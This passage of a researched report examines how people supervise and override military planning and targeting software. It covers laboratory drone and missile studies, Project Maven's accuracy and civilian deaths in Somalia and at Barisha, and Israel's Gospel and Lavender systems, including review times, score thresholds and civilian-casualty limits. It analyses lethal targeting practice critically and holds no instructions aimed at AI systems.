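The dial at least partly solved the workload problem. Shorter intervals had kept people busier when the prompts were fixed, but with the dial, neither how busy people were nor how hard they felt they were working differed significantly between the three starting points.

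Performance still depended on the starting interval. People found the fewest targets and tracked them least well when they began at 30 seconds, and destroyed the most hostile targets when they began at 45. The starting interval had no significant effect on how often, on average, they opened a new schedule. Perhaps frequent alerts interrupted people even when they did not respond, but the experiment could not test this. The interval people chose did not correlate with any measure of performance, so there is no sign that they knew which pace suited them best.

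The best pace of replanning also depends on the goal. *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, another account of the adjustable prompts, reports that more replanning led to more destroyed targets but worse tracking. A commander guarding a convoy might accept that trade, but one who wanted to follow a suspect for hours to learn where he lived would not.

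### Changing the planner's goals

An operator could change the planner's goal instead of correcting each schedule it produced. Changing the goal constrains the planner in advance, and a good constraint should reduce the need for overrides.

Clare (2010), in *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, tested the idea with 30 people in the same simulator. One version of the planner had fixed goals. Another let the operator pick a single goal, such as finding new targets, and a third let the operator combine several equally weighted goals.

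When people could combine goals, they rated their own performance and confidence highest, and they had more spare attention and a better grasp of the situation. But overall performance and workload did not differ significantly between fixed and adjustable goals. Picking a single goal improved results on individual goals, such as finding new targets, but also led to some violations of the rules of engagement, including the destruction of a target without permission.

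A smaller experiment shows why operators and researchers may disagree about whether a change was good. *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (Clare, Cummings and colleagues, 2012) describes earlier work in which six people planned routes for several drones. Their instructions were to hit valuable targets quickly. By that standard, the best plans came from the version of the planner whose goals people could not change.

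The six participants later said they had also considered risk and distance. A plan that scored worse on speed and value might therefore have been safer for the drones. The participants preferred the version that gave them the most control over the goals, and they trusted its plans more. Six people are too few to establish which version was better, but the experiment shows that a deliberate choice can be scored as a mistake.

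### Ninety seconds to change a missile plan

Operators can also use software that helps only when they ask. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues asked people to assign Tomahawk cruise missiles to missions. Each missile needed the right warhead and guidance system for its mission. There were not enough missiles for all the missions, so participants also had to favour important missions, missiles with a better chance of hitting, and ships that were due back in port soon.

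Participants could match missiles to missions by hand or have the software produce a complete plan, which they could then edit. The software's plan always satisfied the strict requirements but was usually not the best available, and the researchers told participants so.

The researchers analysed data from 16 people, mostly MIT students, who had five minutes per plan. In one of their two sessions, an order reversed the mission priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to revise the plan.

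Under this pressure, the odds of calling on the software more often roughly doubled (95 per cent confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42 times). Doubling the odds less than doubles the probability, so an even chance of using the software in the calm session would become about a two in three chance in the rushed one.

Overall performance did not differ significantly between the sessions. The software may have made up for the lost time, or the pressure may have been too mild to matter. With only 16 people, a moderate drop in performance could also have gone undetected.

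Some participants refused to use software they knew was imperfect because they thought they could do better by hand. From what the researchers observed, these people struggled most when the priorities changed. Several others said afterwards that they should have asked for a new plan but had been too rushed to think of it. The participant with the best score in the rushed session asked for the software's plan, judged it good enough and changed the assignment of one pair of missiles.

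That is a single case, but it fits the results of the search mission. The software quickly produced a plan that met all the strict requirements, and the person improved one part of it. Rebuilding the whole plan by hand in 90 seconds would have been much harder.

### Four aircraft and an automatic trigger

In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) compared different amounts of automated help. Twelve people each supervised four simulated armed drones following an air tasking order. Nine were American officers or members of a military training programme for students. Each person flew two 30-minute missions with 19 targets. One mission had seven unexpected events, such as a new target or a damaged drone, and the other had 13.

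The researchers assigned three people to each version of the software.

| Version | What the software did |
|---|---|
| Table | Listed targets, deadlines and arrival times |
| Timeline | Showed the same information as coloured bars |
| Timeline with advice | Also highlighted busy periods and recommended delaying particular attacks |
| Timeline with automatic fire | Armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator stopped it, with up to 30 seconds' warning |

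In the quieter mission, people performed about equally well with all four versions. In the busier one, people with automatic fire scored significantly higher than people with the advice. Scores with the table and the plain timeline fell in between and did not differ significantly from scores with automatic fire.

The researchers had expected the advice to help. It showed operators problems far in the future, and the operators tried to fix them all by requesting later attack times. Moving one attack often created a conflict later in the schedule. The software's recommendations had the same flaw because each one solved a single conflict without checking the rest of the schedule. While operators rearranged attacks that were ten minutes away, drones that needed immediate orders circled without receiving any.

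Unnoticed problems caused most of the drones' delays in every version. In the busy mission, they accounted for 72 per cent of the time drones spent waiting or doing something useless. Sessions with more of this time tended to score lower (correlation −0.89). An operator who spends a minute perfecting one drone's schedule may not notice that another has stopped.

Automatic fire removed much of the routine work but carried a different risk. Headquarters cancelled some attacks during each mission, and the operator had to prevent them. Across all four versions, operators destroyed eight targets they should have spared, seven of them in the busy mission. Operators had about three chances each to make this mistake in the busy mission, and they made it roughly one time in five.

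The mistakes were more common with automatic fire and with the table than with the other two versions, although the numbers were too small for statistical significance. The operators with the table were overloaded. The researchers thought that those with automatic fire had become complacent and left the shooting to the computer. In eight of their 13 successful cancellations, the operators with automatic fire removed the target from the drone's route, which took more steps than using the veto button.

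Automatic fire scored best partly because of how the researchers awarded points. They deducted 45 points for destroying a cancelled target, the same number that an average valid target earned. By the earlier formula for cancelled strikes, stopping an attack was therefore worthwhile only if the operator was right more than half the time. With a heavier penalty for wrongful strikes, automatic fire might not have scored best.

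An earlier experiment at a US Air Force laboratory, reported in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, 2002), had a different result. It also tested 12 people with up to four drones, but software that waited for the operator's consent had advantages over both manual control and software that acted unless the operator stopped it.

The two results seem to conflict partly because the operators had different tasks. Operators in Ruff and colleagues' experiment could approve an action and let the software carry it out. In the MIT experiment, people who received advice still had to arm and fire every weapon themselves, so the advice added to their work. Neither experiment was large enough to show that one arrangement is generally better.

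### Advice that is sometimes wrong

In all these planning tasks, the quality of a schedule was a matter of degree. Other researchers studied simpler decisions, such as whether a picture contained a soldier, where they could tell exactly when the software was wrong.

Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002), in *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task*, tested nearly 275 students in three experiments. The students decided whether pictures of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier. They tended to rely on their own judgement and were more likely to disregard good advice from a machine than from a person. The researchers suggested that people notice and remember machines' mistakes because they expect machines to be perfect.

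In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues found that people who saw an automated aid make errors came to distrust it even when it was reliable. Telling them why the aid might err restored their trust, but it also led them to rely on the aid even when they should not have.

In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007), people chose which enemy unit to attack and which friendly unit to use. The software was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Some versions only organised the information, while others recommended a decision.

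Correct advice made people faster. When the advice was wrong, the versions that recommended a decision reduced accuracy more than the version that organised information, but only with the more reliable software. People whose software was wrong 40 per cent of the time apparently kept checking it.

This makes it harder to apply laboratory results to good software. In the earlier example of planted errors, when only 2 per cent of the advice was wrong, the officer still caught 60 per cent of the mistakes, but override precision fell to about 20 per cent. If the officer also became less watchful and caught only 30 per cent, precision would fall to about 11 per cent.

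People can adjust how much they rely on an aid if they know how reliable it is. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, had 24 people decide whether to shoot at simulated soldiers. The aid sent a radio query and reported "friend" if the soldier's equipment answered. Otherwise it reported "unknown", which could mean an enemy or a friend with broken equipment.

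The more often "unknown" means an enemy, the less additional evidence a soldier needs before firing. The researchers varied the aid's reliability but told only half the participants how reliable it was. Those who knew adjusted their thresholds for firing more appropriately. Like the uninformed participants, the Patriot crews of 2003 lacked this information, because the Army had not taught them how often their system misclassified aircraft.

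In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined results from 20 studies and estimated that people on average do worse with an aid than without one when it is less than about 70 per cent reliable. The figure is a rough guide because it covers many kinds of task. For example, someone who can barely see the target may benefit from an aid that would only mislead a person with a clear view.

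### When intervention helped, and how far the results apply

People improved performance most clearly when they supplied something the software lacked, such as a view of the whole map in the search mission. An officer who knows about a wedding near a target has the same kind of advantage. When the software already had all the relevant information and the task was to calculate quickly, as in tracking, people did not measurably improve performance.

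The effort each change required also mattered. Adding a search area took a few clicks, and the planner calculated the consequences. Delaying an attack in the four-aircraft experiment could disrupt later attacks, which the operator had to deal with while other drones waited. The crews over Iraq in 1991 had faced a similar problem when a new target left them without a tanker. A planner that recalculated everything after each change would make good changes easier, but it would also make it easier to change too much.

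These conclusions are based on tests of a small number of people. Several of the experiments used the same simulator, and 16 of the 29 people who tested the dial had already taken part in an earlier experiment with it. The papers therefore provide less independent confirmation than the same number of unrelated studies would.

Most participants were students or other young adults with half an hour to two hours of training. In the missile study, participants did better in their second session than in their first, so they were still learning during the test. Trained planners might edit more skilfully, or they might be more set in their habits. The search experiment gives some reason to expect them to differ, because none of its nine cooperative operators had military experience, and the participants who had such experience tended to dislike unmanned vehicles.

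The simulated missions were also simpler than combat. In the search experiment, nobody could shoot down the vehicles, and the targets followed fixed routes without trying to hide. The operator could rely on the chat messages from headquarters. A real enemy who noticed that drones kept returning to one area could move elsewhere or leave decoys there.

No lives depended on the participants' decisions. The missile planners earned 10 dollars for an hour's work, and the best of them won a 60-dollar gift certificate. Real consequences might make officers check recommendations more carefully, or make them reluctant to overrule a computer and take the blame. The sessions lasted five to 30 minutes and kept participants busy throughout, so the tests could not reproduce the long, uneventful watches that had made it hard for Patriot crews to stay alert.

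## Project Maven and the first AI target detection, 2017 to 2024

In April 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to give American forces software that could pick out people, vehicles and weapons in pictures. Unlike the planners in the laboratory experiments, this software learned from examples. Journalists and researchers have published figures on its accuracy and on how efficiently soldiers worked with it, but nobody has published a count of the detections that soldiers rejected.

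### Finding objects in drone video

American drones filmed far more than people could watch. In one case, five people watched drone footage all day and still missed a lot (Bateman and Manson, 2026, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*). Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine intelligence officer who ran Maven until late 2021, wanted software to do the first search. For a demonstration, a colleague paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model that put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared (Kraus, 2026, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book about Maven).

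Maven's detectors worked much like the one in the orchard example. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of the book, explains that training a single algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labeled images. The early algorithms could mark a person or a vehicle, but an analyst still had to work out whether the person was a fighter or a farmer.

The Maven team deployed its first algorithms in Somalia in December 2017. Kraus recounts that the special forces there found the software useless and disconnected it. A contractor later helped them get some use from it, and during one raid an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom human screeners had missed, but more than half of Maven's detections were wrong.

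Operators would therefore have been right more often if they had ignored every early Maven detection than if they had believed every one, though they would have missed the person in the bushes. Override rates also don't include cases where operators disconnected the software.

### The map and the approval steps

At first, operators usually saw Maven's detections inside whatever program they already used to watch drone video. Cukor wanted a single map on which an officer could click a dot and get its coordinates. Google, an early partner, did not renew its contract after employees protested in 2018. Palantir, a data-analysis company, built the map, which became the Maven Smart System.

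By 2024, the version of Maven at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* describes a map that outlines possible targets in yellow, and friendly forces and no-strike zones such as schools and hospitals in blue.

People can intervene at several points before a strike. An analyst reviews the software's label and can correct it. Someone must then choose the object as a target and request a strike, which the chain of command must approve. The system can also rank the available aircraft and launchers by time to strike, distance and fuel, and a user picks one. After the strike, analysts examine the damage.

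The system waits for approval, but that does not guarantee a careful review. According to Kraus's account of the book, one officer described agreeing with the algorithm in a rapid rhythm, "Accept. Accept. Accept." The officer may have been looking at a row of obvious tanks or may have stopped checking, and a count of approvals could not show which.

### A live firing and a team of 20

In 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing Maven for artillery. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* reproduces the opening of a Bloomberg feature about the first live firing, on a summer evening in North Carolina. It was the first time American soldiers had struck a target found by an AI program. The program identified an old tank in satellite images and prompted soldiers to confirm it. Once they did, the system sent a rocket launcher the message to fire, and the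 rocket destroyed the tank.

The firing showed that a detection could pass from a satellite picture to a launcher after a person approved it. Because the target was a single tank on a training range, the firing did not show how often the program would have mistaken a tractor for a tank, or whether the soldiers would have noticed.

The corps turned the test into a regular series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which progressed from simulations to live rounds. In the best-known result, a targeting team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the American team of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq (Probasco, 2024, *Building the Tech Coalition*).

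Probasco, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and her colleagues interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one development exercise in June 2023. They studied how the military built the system and did not run a trial. The paper does not define "performance" or report the number of correct targets or rejected detections. The 2003 team also worked in a real war against an enemy who moved and hid, while the corps was practising.

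Even if a team of 20 perfectly matched the 2003 standard, the result would mainly concern speed and staffing. All the acknowledged strikes on Iraqi leaders that year failed to kill their intended targets, so the team could work quickly and still attack the wrong buildings.

Army leaders hoped that units would eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour. Probasco counts dismissing a target as a decision, as well as choosing one, so units could meet this goal while rejecting most of what the software found. At that rate, 20 people would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision, or 24 seconds each if three people had to look at every case.

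### How accurate the soldiers and the software were

The published accuracy figures come from journalists. Bloomberg reported how accurately the corps's soldiers and Maven identified tanks, and The Kyiv Independent repeated those figures, including the one for accuracy in snow. The other figures come from Manson's book.

| Who or what, and where | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Soldiers identifying tanks | 84% |
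| Maven identifying tanks | about 60% |
| Maven in snow | 30% |
| Maven models in Afghanistan | 70% |
| The same models in the Philippines | 30% |
| First Maven models in unfamiliar terrain | under 30%, at times under 10% |

The models detected people successfully against the dusty yellow ground of Afghanistan but did worse against the green jungle of the Philippines. Their training images mostly showed deserts, which probably explains much of the drop in performance.

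None of these reports gives the number of false detections or how often soldiers rejected them. If "84 per cent" means the share of tanks that soldiers found, it is a hit rate, and a program could reach 100 per cent by marking every object as a tank. No one published a score for soldiers and software working together.

The two scores do allow a rough calculation. Suppose 100 tanks appear in a large set of pictures. Soldiers with time to study every picture find 84, and the software finds 60. If the soldiers look only at the boxes the software has drawn, the team cannot find more than 60, however good the soldiers are. If they search every picture, accept all the software's correct boxes, and miss tanks independently of it, the team finds:

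100 × (1 − 0.16 × 0.40) ≈ 94 tanks

But searching every picture takes all the time that the software was supposed to save. If the soldiers have time for only a quarter of the pictures, chosen at random, they find 21 tanks alone. Software that finds 60, or even 30 in snow, would then be a large improvement, provided it doesn't produce more false alarms than they can check. Maven could therefore be worse than a soldier at recognising a tank and still help an army that has too few soldiers to search every picture.

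Probasco found that operators switched off algorithms whose accuracy had fallen. In another case, soldiers noticed that changing weather had worsened an algorithm's performance and worked with its developers to improve it. Switching off an algorithm may have prevented more mistakes than rejecting its detections one by one.

Developers also retrained the algorithms often. Early in the war in Ukraine, American staff phoned technology companies to have them retrained overnight for snow and tanks. A published accuracy figure may therefore describe software that soldiers no longer use. The programme also brought in the company MORSE to test the algorithms continuously, so records of false detections probably exist, but the public has not seen them.

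### Civilian deaths in Somalia

In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) looked for the software's effect in records of civilian deaths. Shabibi compared alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after Maven arrived in December 2017. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, published the investigation with The Intercept in November 2026. The counts in the table are from Bot Mutiny's summary of the investigation, *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), and the deaths per strike are calculated from those counts.

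| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. If each strike had remained as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher average toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

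The share of harmful strikes rose from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but the rise may be due to chance. If the risk per strike had not changed, a gap at least that large would still occur roughly one time in four.

The death counts are also uncertain. Airwars relies heavily on local reports and grades their quality. An archived version of Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* lists between 91 and 167 civilian deaths since 2007 in incidents that it graded "fair" or that American forces had confirmed. The two periods in the investigation add up to at least 104 deaths, more than the lower figure for the whole campaign. The investigation therefore probably included incidents with weaker evidence, unless Airwars had revised its records.

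The official count is far lower, at five confirmed deaths. In 2018, US Africa Command tracked 14 allegations of civilian casualties in Somalia and judged two credible, according to a document obtained by The Intercept (2019). The document and a former special forces commander's remarks suggested that the command might be counting all military-age men as combatants. If so, its civilian casualty figures would be too low both before and after Maven.

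### What else changed in Somalia

In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly declared parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which lifted President Obama's near-certainty rule there (The Intercept, 2020). The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised civilian deaths even without the software.

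The rule change also fell within the "before" period, so commanders could already strike under the looser rules for about nine of those 24 months. A comparison that began in March 2017 would better separate the software's effect from that of the rules, although it would include fewer strikes.

Maven came into full use gradually. Special forces in Somalia disconnected it at first, so it cannot have influenced strikes during that period. The number of strikes it assisted is classified.

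Presidents' decisions explain the number of American strikes in Somalia better than the software does. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* cites counts by the think tank New America, which differ from those of Airwars. New America counted 48 strikes in Obama's eight years, 219 in Trump's first term and 51 under Biden. Strikes fell by about three quarters from Trump's first term to Biden's, even as Maven spread through the American military. They then rose to at least 190 in roughly the first year and a half of Trump's second term.

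More strikes can also mean weaker evidence for each one. A senior Somali security official told The Nation for *Death From Above* that there was not enough intelligence to justify the air strikes. If strikes more than doubled while informants on the ground remained scarce, commanders may have acted on cases they would once have dropped.

Maven could have either reduced or increased deaths, given these figures. Looser rules might have raised deaths from 0.39 to 0.70 per strike, and Maven might then have reduced them to 0.52. Or the rules might have made no difference, and Maven might have caused the whole rise from 0.39 to 0.52. According to the investigation, other factors contributed, and secrecy makes the software's role almost impossible to establish. Its narrower finding, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm in Somalia, is consistent with the data. If Maven did greatly reduce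 deaths, other causes must have increased them by even more.

To better estimate Maven's effect, researchers would need to know which strikes used it and compare them with other strikes under the same rules. They would also need to account for the difficulty of each case, because officers may turn to the software when a target is hard to see.

### The strike at Barisha

The investigation also describes a strike in which Maven's role is better known. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. While most surveillance was trained on the compound, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. In 2026, Manson's book revealed the software's role.

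Shabibi connects this detection with a vehicle carrying a farm worker named Barakat and two friends, about 300 metres from the raid. Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that they were on their way home from an olive press when helicopters attacked. He lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. His friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. After NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

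As far as anyone has reported, the software correctly detected a vehicle. A person decided to attack it. If Barakat's account is correct, the fatal mistake was about who was inside, and the detection would count as a success in a test that scored only Maven's labels. The public account does not include what else the commander knew, so it is unclear whether he trusted the software too much or misread other evidence.

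The software probably still affected the outcome. Human observers had missed the vehicle, so without Maven the three men might have driven past. But if the vehicle had carried fighters coming to defend al-Baghdadi, the same detection might have saved American soldiers. Better detection gives commanders more objects to judge, and it reduces wrongful strikes only if they can tell which are dangerous.

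### The argument that Maven makes strikes more accurate

The Intercept's article includes no response from the Pentagon, but officers have praised Maven elsewhere. General Erik Kurilla, who led the 18th Airborne Corps and later Central Command, credited the exercise's workflow tools with improving the "speed and precision" of targeting teams. Palantir told The Intercept and Airwars that the software was critical to protecting civilians in war.

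Supporters argue that people get tired, overlook things and shoot at their own side. *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (Manson, 2026) reports that Cukor wanted to reduce mistakes in which American forces killed civilians, allies and each other. He also pushed the military to use barely tested software in real wars, because he thought that was the only way to improve it and teach soldiers when to trust it.

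Another member of the Maven team blamed Google's resistance for the deaths of ten Afghan civilians in an American drone strike during the 2021 withdrawal from Kabul. Maven had played no part in the strike, and he argued that better software for analyzing the drone's video would have saved them. An object detector might have done so by spotting civilians near the target, but it could not have determined whether a suspect was a militant.

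A colleague who had witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011 told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human". The tank figures contradict this as a general claim, but the case of the person in the bushes supports a narrower one, that software sometimes detects what people miss. A Google engineer who opposed the project complained that people who promise it will save lives never explain how.

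Greater accuracy would not necessarily mean fewer deaths. An official told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit from under 100 a day to 1,000. With a 10 per cent error rate, 100 strikes would include 10 on the wrong target. If better software halved the error rate but the military carried out 1,000 strikes, that number would rise to 50.

In February 2024 the United States bombed targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that Maven had helped to find them, which Bennett-Jones calls the first such public statement about individual American strikes. Local reports said that up to three civilians had died in Iraq. According to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, the military first judged it "more likely than not" that two had died, and in July 2025 it confirmed one death,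 that of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

The Independent's *'We want to use it for everything'* (2026) reports that Central Command later said it "did not know" about the use of AI in the strikes. If the command kept no record of which targets Maven had found, even its own analysts could not work out how often officers rejected the software's detections or whether the strikes they approved were more accurate because of it.

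## Thresholds, casualty limits and review time in Gaza and Ukraine, 2022 to 2025

On 7 October 2023, Hamas led an attack on southern Israel that killed about 1,200 people, and Israel responded with an exceptionally heavy bombing campaign in Gaza. Software helped Israeli analysts find targets. Journalists and the Israeli military disagree about how carefully people checked the software's suggestions, and nobody has published an override rate. There is better evidence about the limits commanders set in advance, which they loosened within hours of the attack.

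### What Gospel and Lavender do

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings and other sites to attack. The Washington Post describes it as hundreds of algorithms that search intercepted messages, satellite pictures and social media. One of them searched thousands of photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging of rocket pits. An analyst vets each suggestion, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the "target bank", a store of targets ready for attack.

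Aviv Kohavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said that analysts used to find 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that Gospel produced 100 a day. If analysts had rejected 90 of each day's 100, they would still have added targets 73 times as fast as before. A high rejection rate can therefore accompany far more bombing.

According to +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), which draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, the Lavender program learned the habits of known militants and then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how closely their habits matched. Belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones often raised the score. Police officers, civil defence workers and militants' relatives could score highly because they communicated in similar ways. One source said the training data had included civil defence workers, labelled as Hamas operatives.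 Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked person went home.

The Israeli military rejects this description. In a statement published in The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denies using AI to predict whether a person is a terrorist. That is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of the AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described a system, which he did not call Lavender, that compared people with known militants, and said "we rank the results and determine the threshold".

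### Twenty seconds or five hours

A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked, and checked only that the target was a man. The army assumed that a woman on the list was a mistake, because Hamas's military wing has no female members. This check was of the person's identity, and officers still had to consider the expected civilian deaths before a strike.

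The sources said that about two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that 90 per cent were linked to Hamas. The army then, they said, let officers adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind each name.

The military's own account of its procedures (IDF, 2024) describes a much slower process. An analyst must examine the evidence independently, a second intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The civil rights group ACRI cites reports of a similar two-person check on every Gospel recommendation. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, says that lawyers and commanders sometimes rejected the software's targets and sent them back, but he gives no figure (Elliott, 2024, *Expedient or Reckless?*).

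Sources later told The Washington Post that vetting a target took from three minutes to five hours. Kahn and colleagues cite the Post's article when they call the claim of seconds-long reviews "likely incorrect", but the article also supports part of the original claim. Before the war, an analyst needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, and the military cut this to one when the war began. Some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without confirming the prediction at all, and at certain times the only check was that the target was male.

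For *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), The New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and found that checks differed from unit to unit. Some officers would confirm that a man was a militant only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The military denied that this was its policy and said superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

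Most of these sources are anonymous, partly because it is a crime for Israeli soldiers to describe military technology without permission. Still, three news organisations heard from sources about very shallow checks, and two of them also heard about thorough ones. Most likely both happened, but nobody outside the military knows in what proportions.

The more names there were, the less time was available to review each one. Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak, and about 300 soldiers worked in the military's target centre. If all 300 had divided the list among themselves and done nothing else, the review would have taken about 40 minutes at 20 seconds a name, about six hours at three minutes a name, and 77 eight-hour days at five hours a name.

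Elliott, a war crimes researcher, makes a similar calculation for lawyers. Israel announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and he guesses that about ten military lawyers were on duty at a time. That would allow nearly 17 minutes of a lawyer's time for each target, which Elliott thinks is too little for diligent review. In a published reply, Cox, a former American military lawyer, argued that many targets don't need a lawyer because well-trained commanders can spot legal problems themselves. Cox had reviewed thousands of targets, and said that his objections had prevented several mistakes that would have killed civilians.

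An Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press (2025) about another error that a human caught. The targeting system had marked a list of people as possible fighters, and the only evidence in their files was a spreadsheet with the Arabic title "finals". The spreadsheet listed at least 1,000 school students who were due to sit an exam. The officer recognized this and stopped the mistake. A reviewer who checked only whether each student was male would have missed it.

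Even the military might struggle to count such catches. Former officials told The Washington Post that reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source, so a commander who refused a target could not have known whether he was overriding an algorithm. NE Herald's *Lavender and Gospel* includes a military statement that Gospel's goal was a "complete match" between its recommendation and a person's own identification, but analysts could also produce a match by copying the recommendation.

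### Lowering the score that makes someone a target

People choose the Lavender score above which a person counts as a suspected militant. B. told +972 that superiors shouted at officers to bring more targets, and that on days when officers ran out of targets, they "attacked at a lower threshold". Lowering the threshold classed more police officers and civil defence workers as suspected militants.

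The figures in this example are invented. A strict threshold flags 5,000 people, 95 per cent of them correctly. Commanders want more targets and choose a looser one, which flags 10,000 people, 80 per cent of them correctly.

| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 5,000 | 10,000 | Twice as many |
| Militants correctly flagged | 4,750 | 8,000 | 68% more |
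| People wrongly flagged | 250 | 2,000 | Eight times as many |

The number of wrongly flagged people rises eightfold, although nobody has overridden a recommendation. The new accuracy of 80 per cent understates the change. Of the 5,000 extra people flagged, 3,250 are militants and 1,750 are not, so the software is right about only 65 per cent of them.

Reviewers could undo the damage only by catching 1,750 of the 2,000 mistakes, or 88 per cent, without also rejecting real militants. Checking that each target is a man would catch almost none of the mistakes if nearly everyone on the list is a man. The looser threshold reduces total harm only if attacking the wrong person is less than about 1.9 times as bad as missing a militant. If it is nine times as bad, as in the earlier examples, the looser threshold causes far more harm than it prevents.

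Lavender's reported accuracy of 90 per cent applies only to the threshold that the army tested. If it had held for all 37,000 names, 3,700 of them would have been wrong, but a list that long probably included many people with weaker scores. The meaning of "linked to Hamas" matters more than the sample size, since chance would shift a result from 300 names by only about three percentage points. One source asked whether the phrase covered people who had left the organisation or who helped it without pay. A checker who thought it did would have counted such people as correct identifications.

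Kahn and colleagues think that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, similarly told The National (2024) that if things were going wrong, it was because people had set the wrong rules, not because the machines were malfunctioning. He also warned against jumping to conclusions, because Israel had not given outsiders access to its systems. Wrong rules and malfunctions are harder to tell apart than his remark suggests, because a threshold that is too low produces errors that look like software faults.

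### Civilian deaths allowed per strike

The best-documented changes are to the limits on how many civilians an officer could put at risk. New York Times reporters reviewed military records and confirmed the contents of the orders with officers familiar with them.

| Date | What the rules allowed |
|---|---|
| Earlier wars in Gaza | Often no expected civilian deaths, sometimes up to five, rarely ten or more |
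| 7 October 2023, 1 p.m. | Mid-ranking officers could risk up to 20 civilians in each strike, even to kill the lowest-ranking fighters |
| 8 October, 10.50 p.m. | All strikes together could endanger up to 500 civilians a day |
| 10 October | No daily limit |
| 5 November | Officers needed special permission to risk more than ten civilians when attacking low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat to Israeli infantry |
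| Late January 2024 | Officers needed special permission for nearly all strikes that deadly, except against the most senior commanders |

The order of 7 October also made "roof knocks" optional. These small warning shots give people time to leave a building, and officers said they became rare.

+972's sources gave slightly different limits. One said 20 civilians were allowed for each junior militant, while B. said the limit was 15 in the first week, then fell to five and later rose again. The military says that it assesses the expected harm of every strike individually and never by category, though it acknowledged to The New York Times that its rules of engagement had changed. In principle, an officer could assess each strike individually and still work under a limit, but several of +972's sources said that in practice nobody weighed the individual cases.

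The orders also moved decisions down the ranks. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American strike that planners expected to kill more than 30 civilians had to go to the secretary of defense. In Gaza, a mid-ranking officer could accept 20 deaths without asking anyone, unless the target was close to a sensitive site such as a school. Senior generals or political leaders had to approve strikes that endangered more than 100 civilians, and they approved them for a handful of Hamas leaders. Airwars estimates that the late October strike that killed one of them, Ibrahim Biari, also killed at least 125 other people.

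When the casualty limit fell to five, B. said, attacks became very difficult because officers could not bomb a house while the whole family was at home. The limit stopped strikes on people whom the software had marked and an officer had accepted as targets, without anyone having to decide that the software was wrong.

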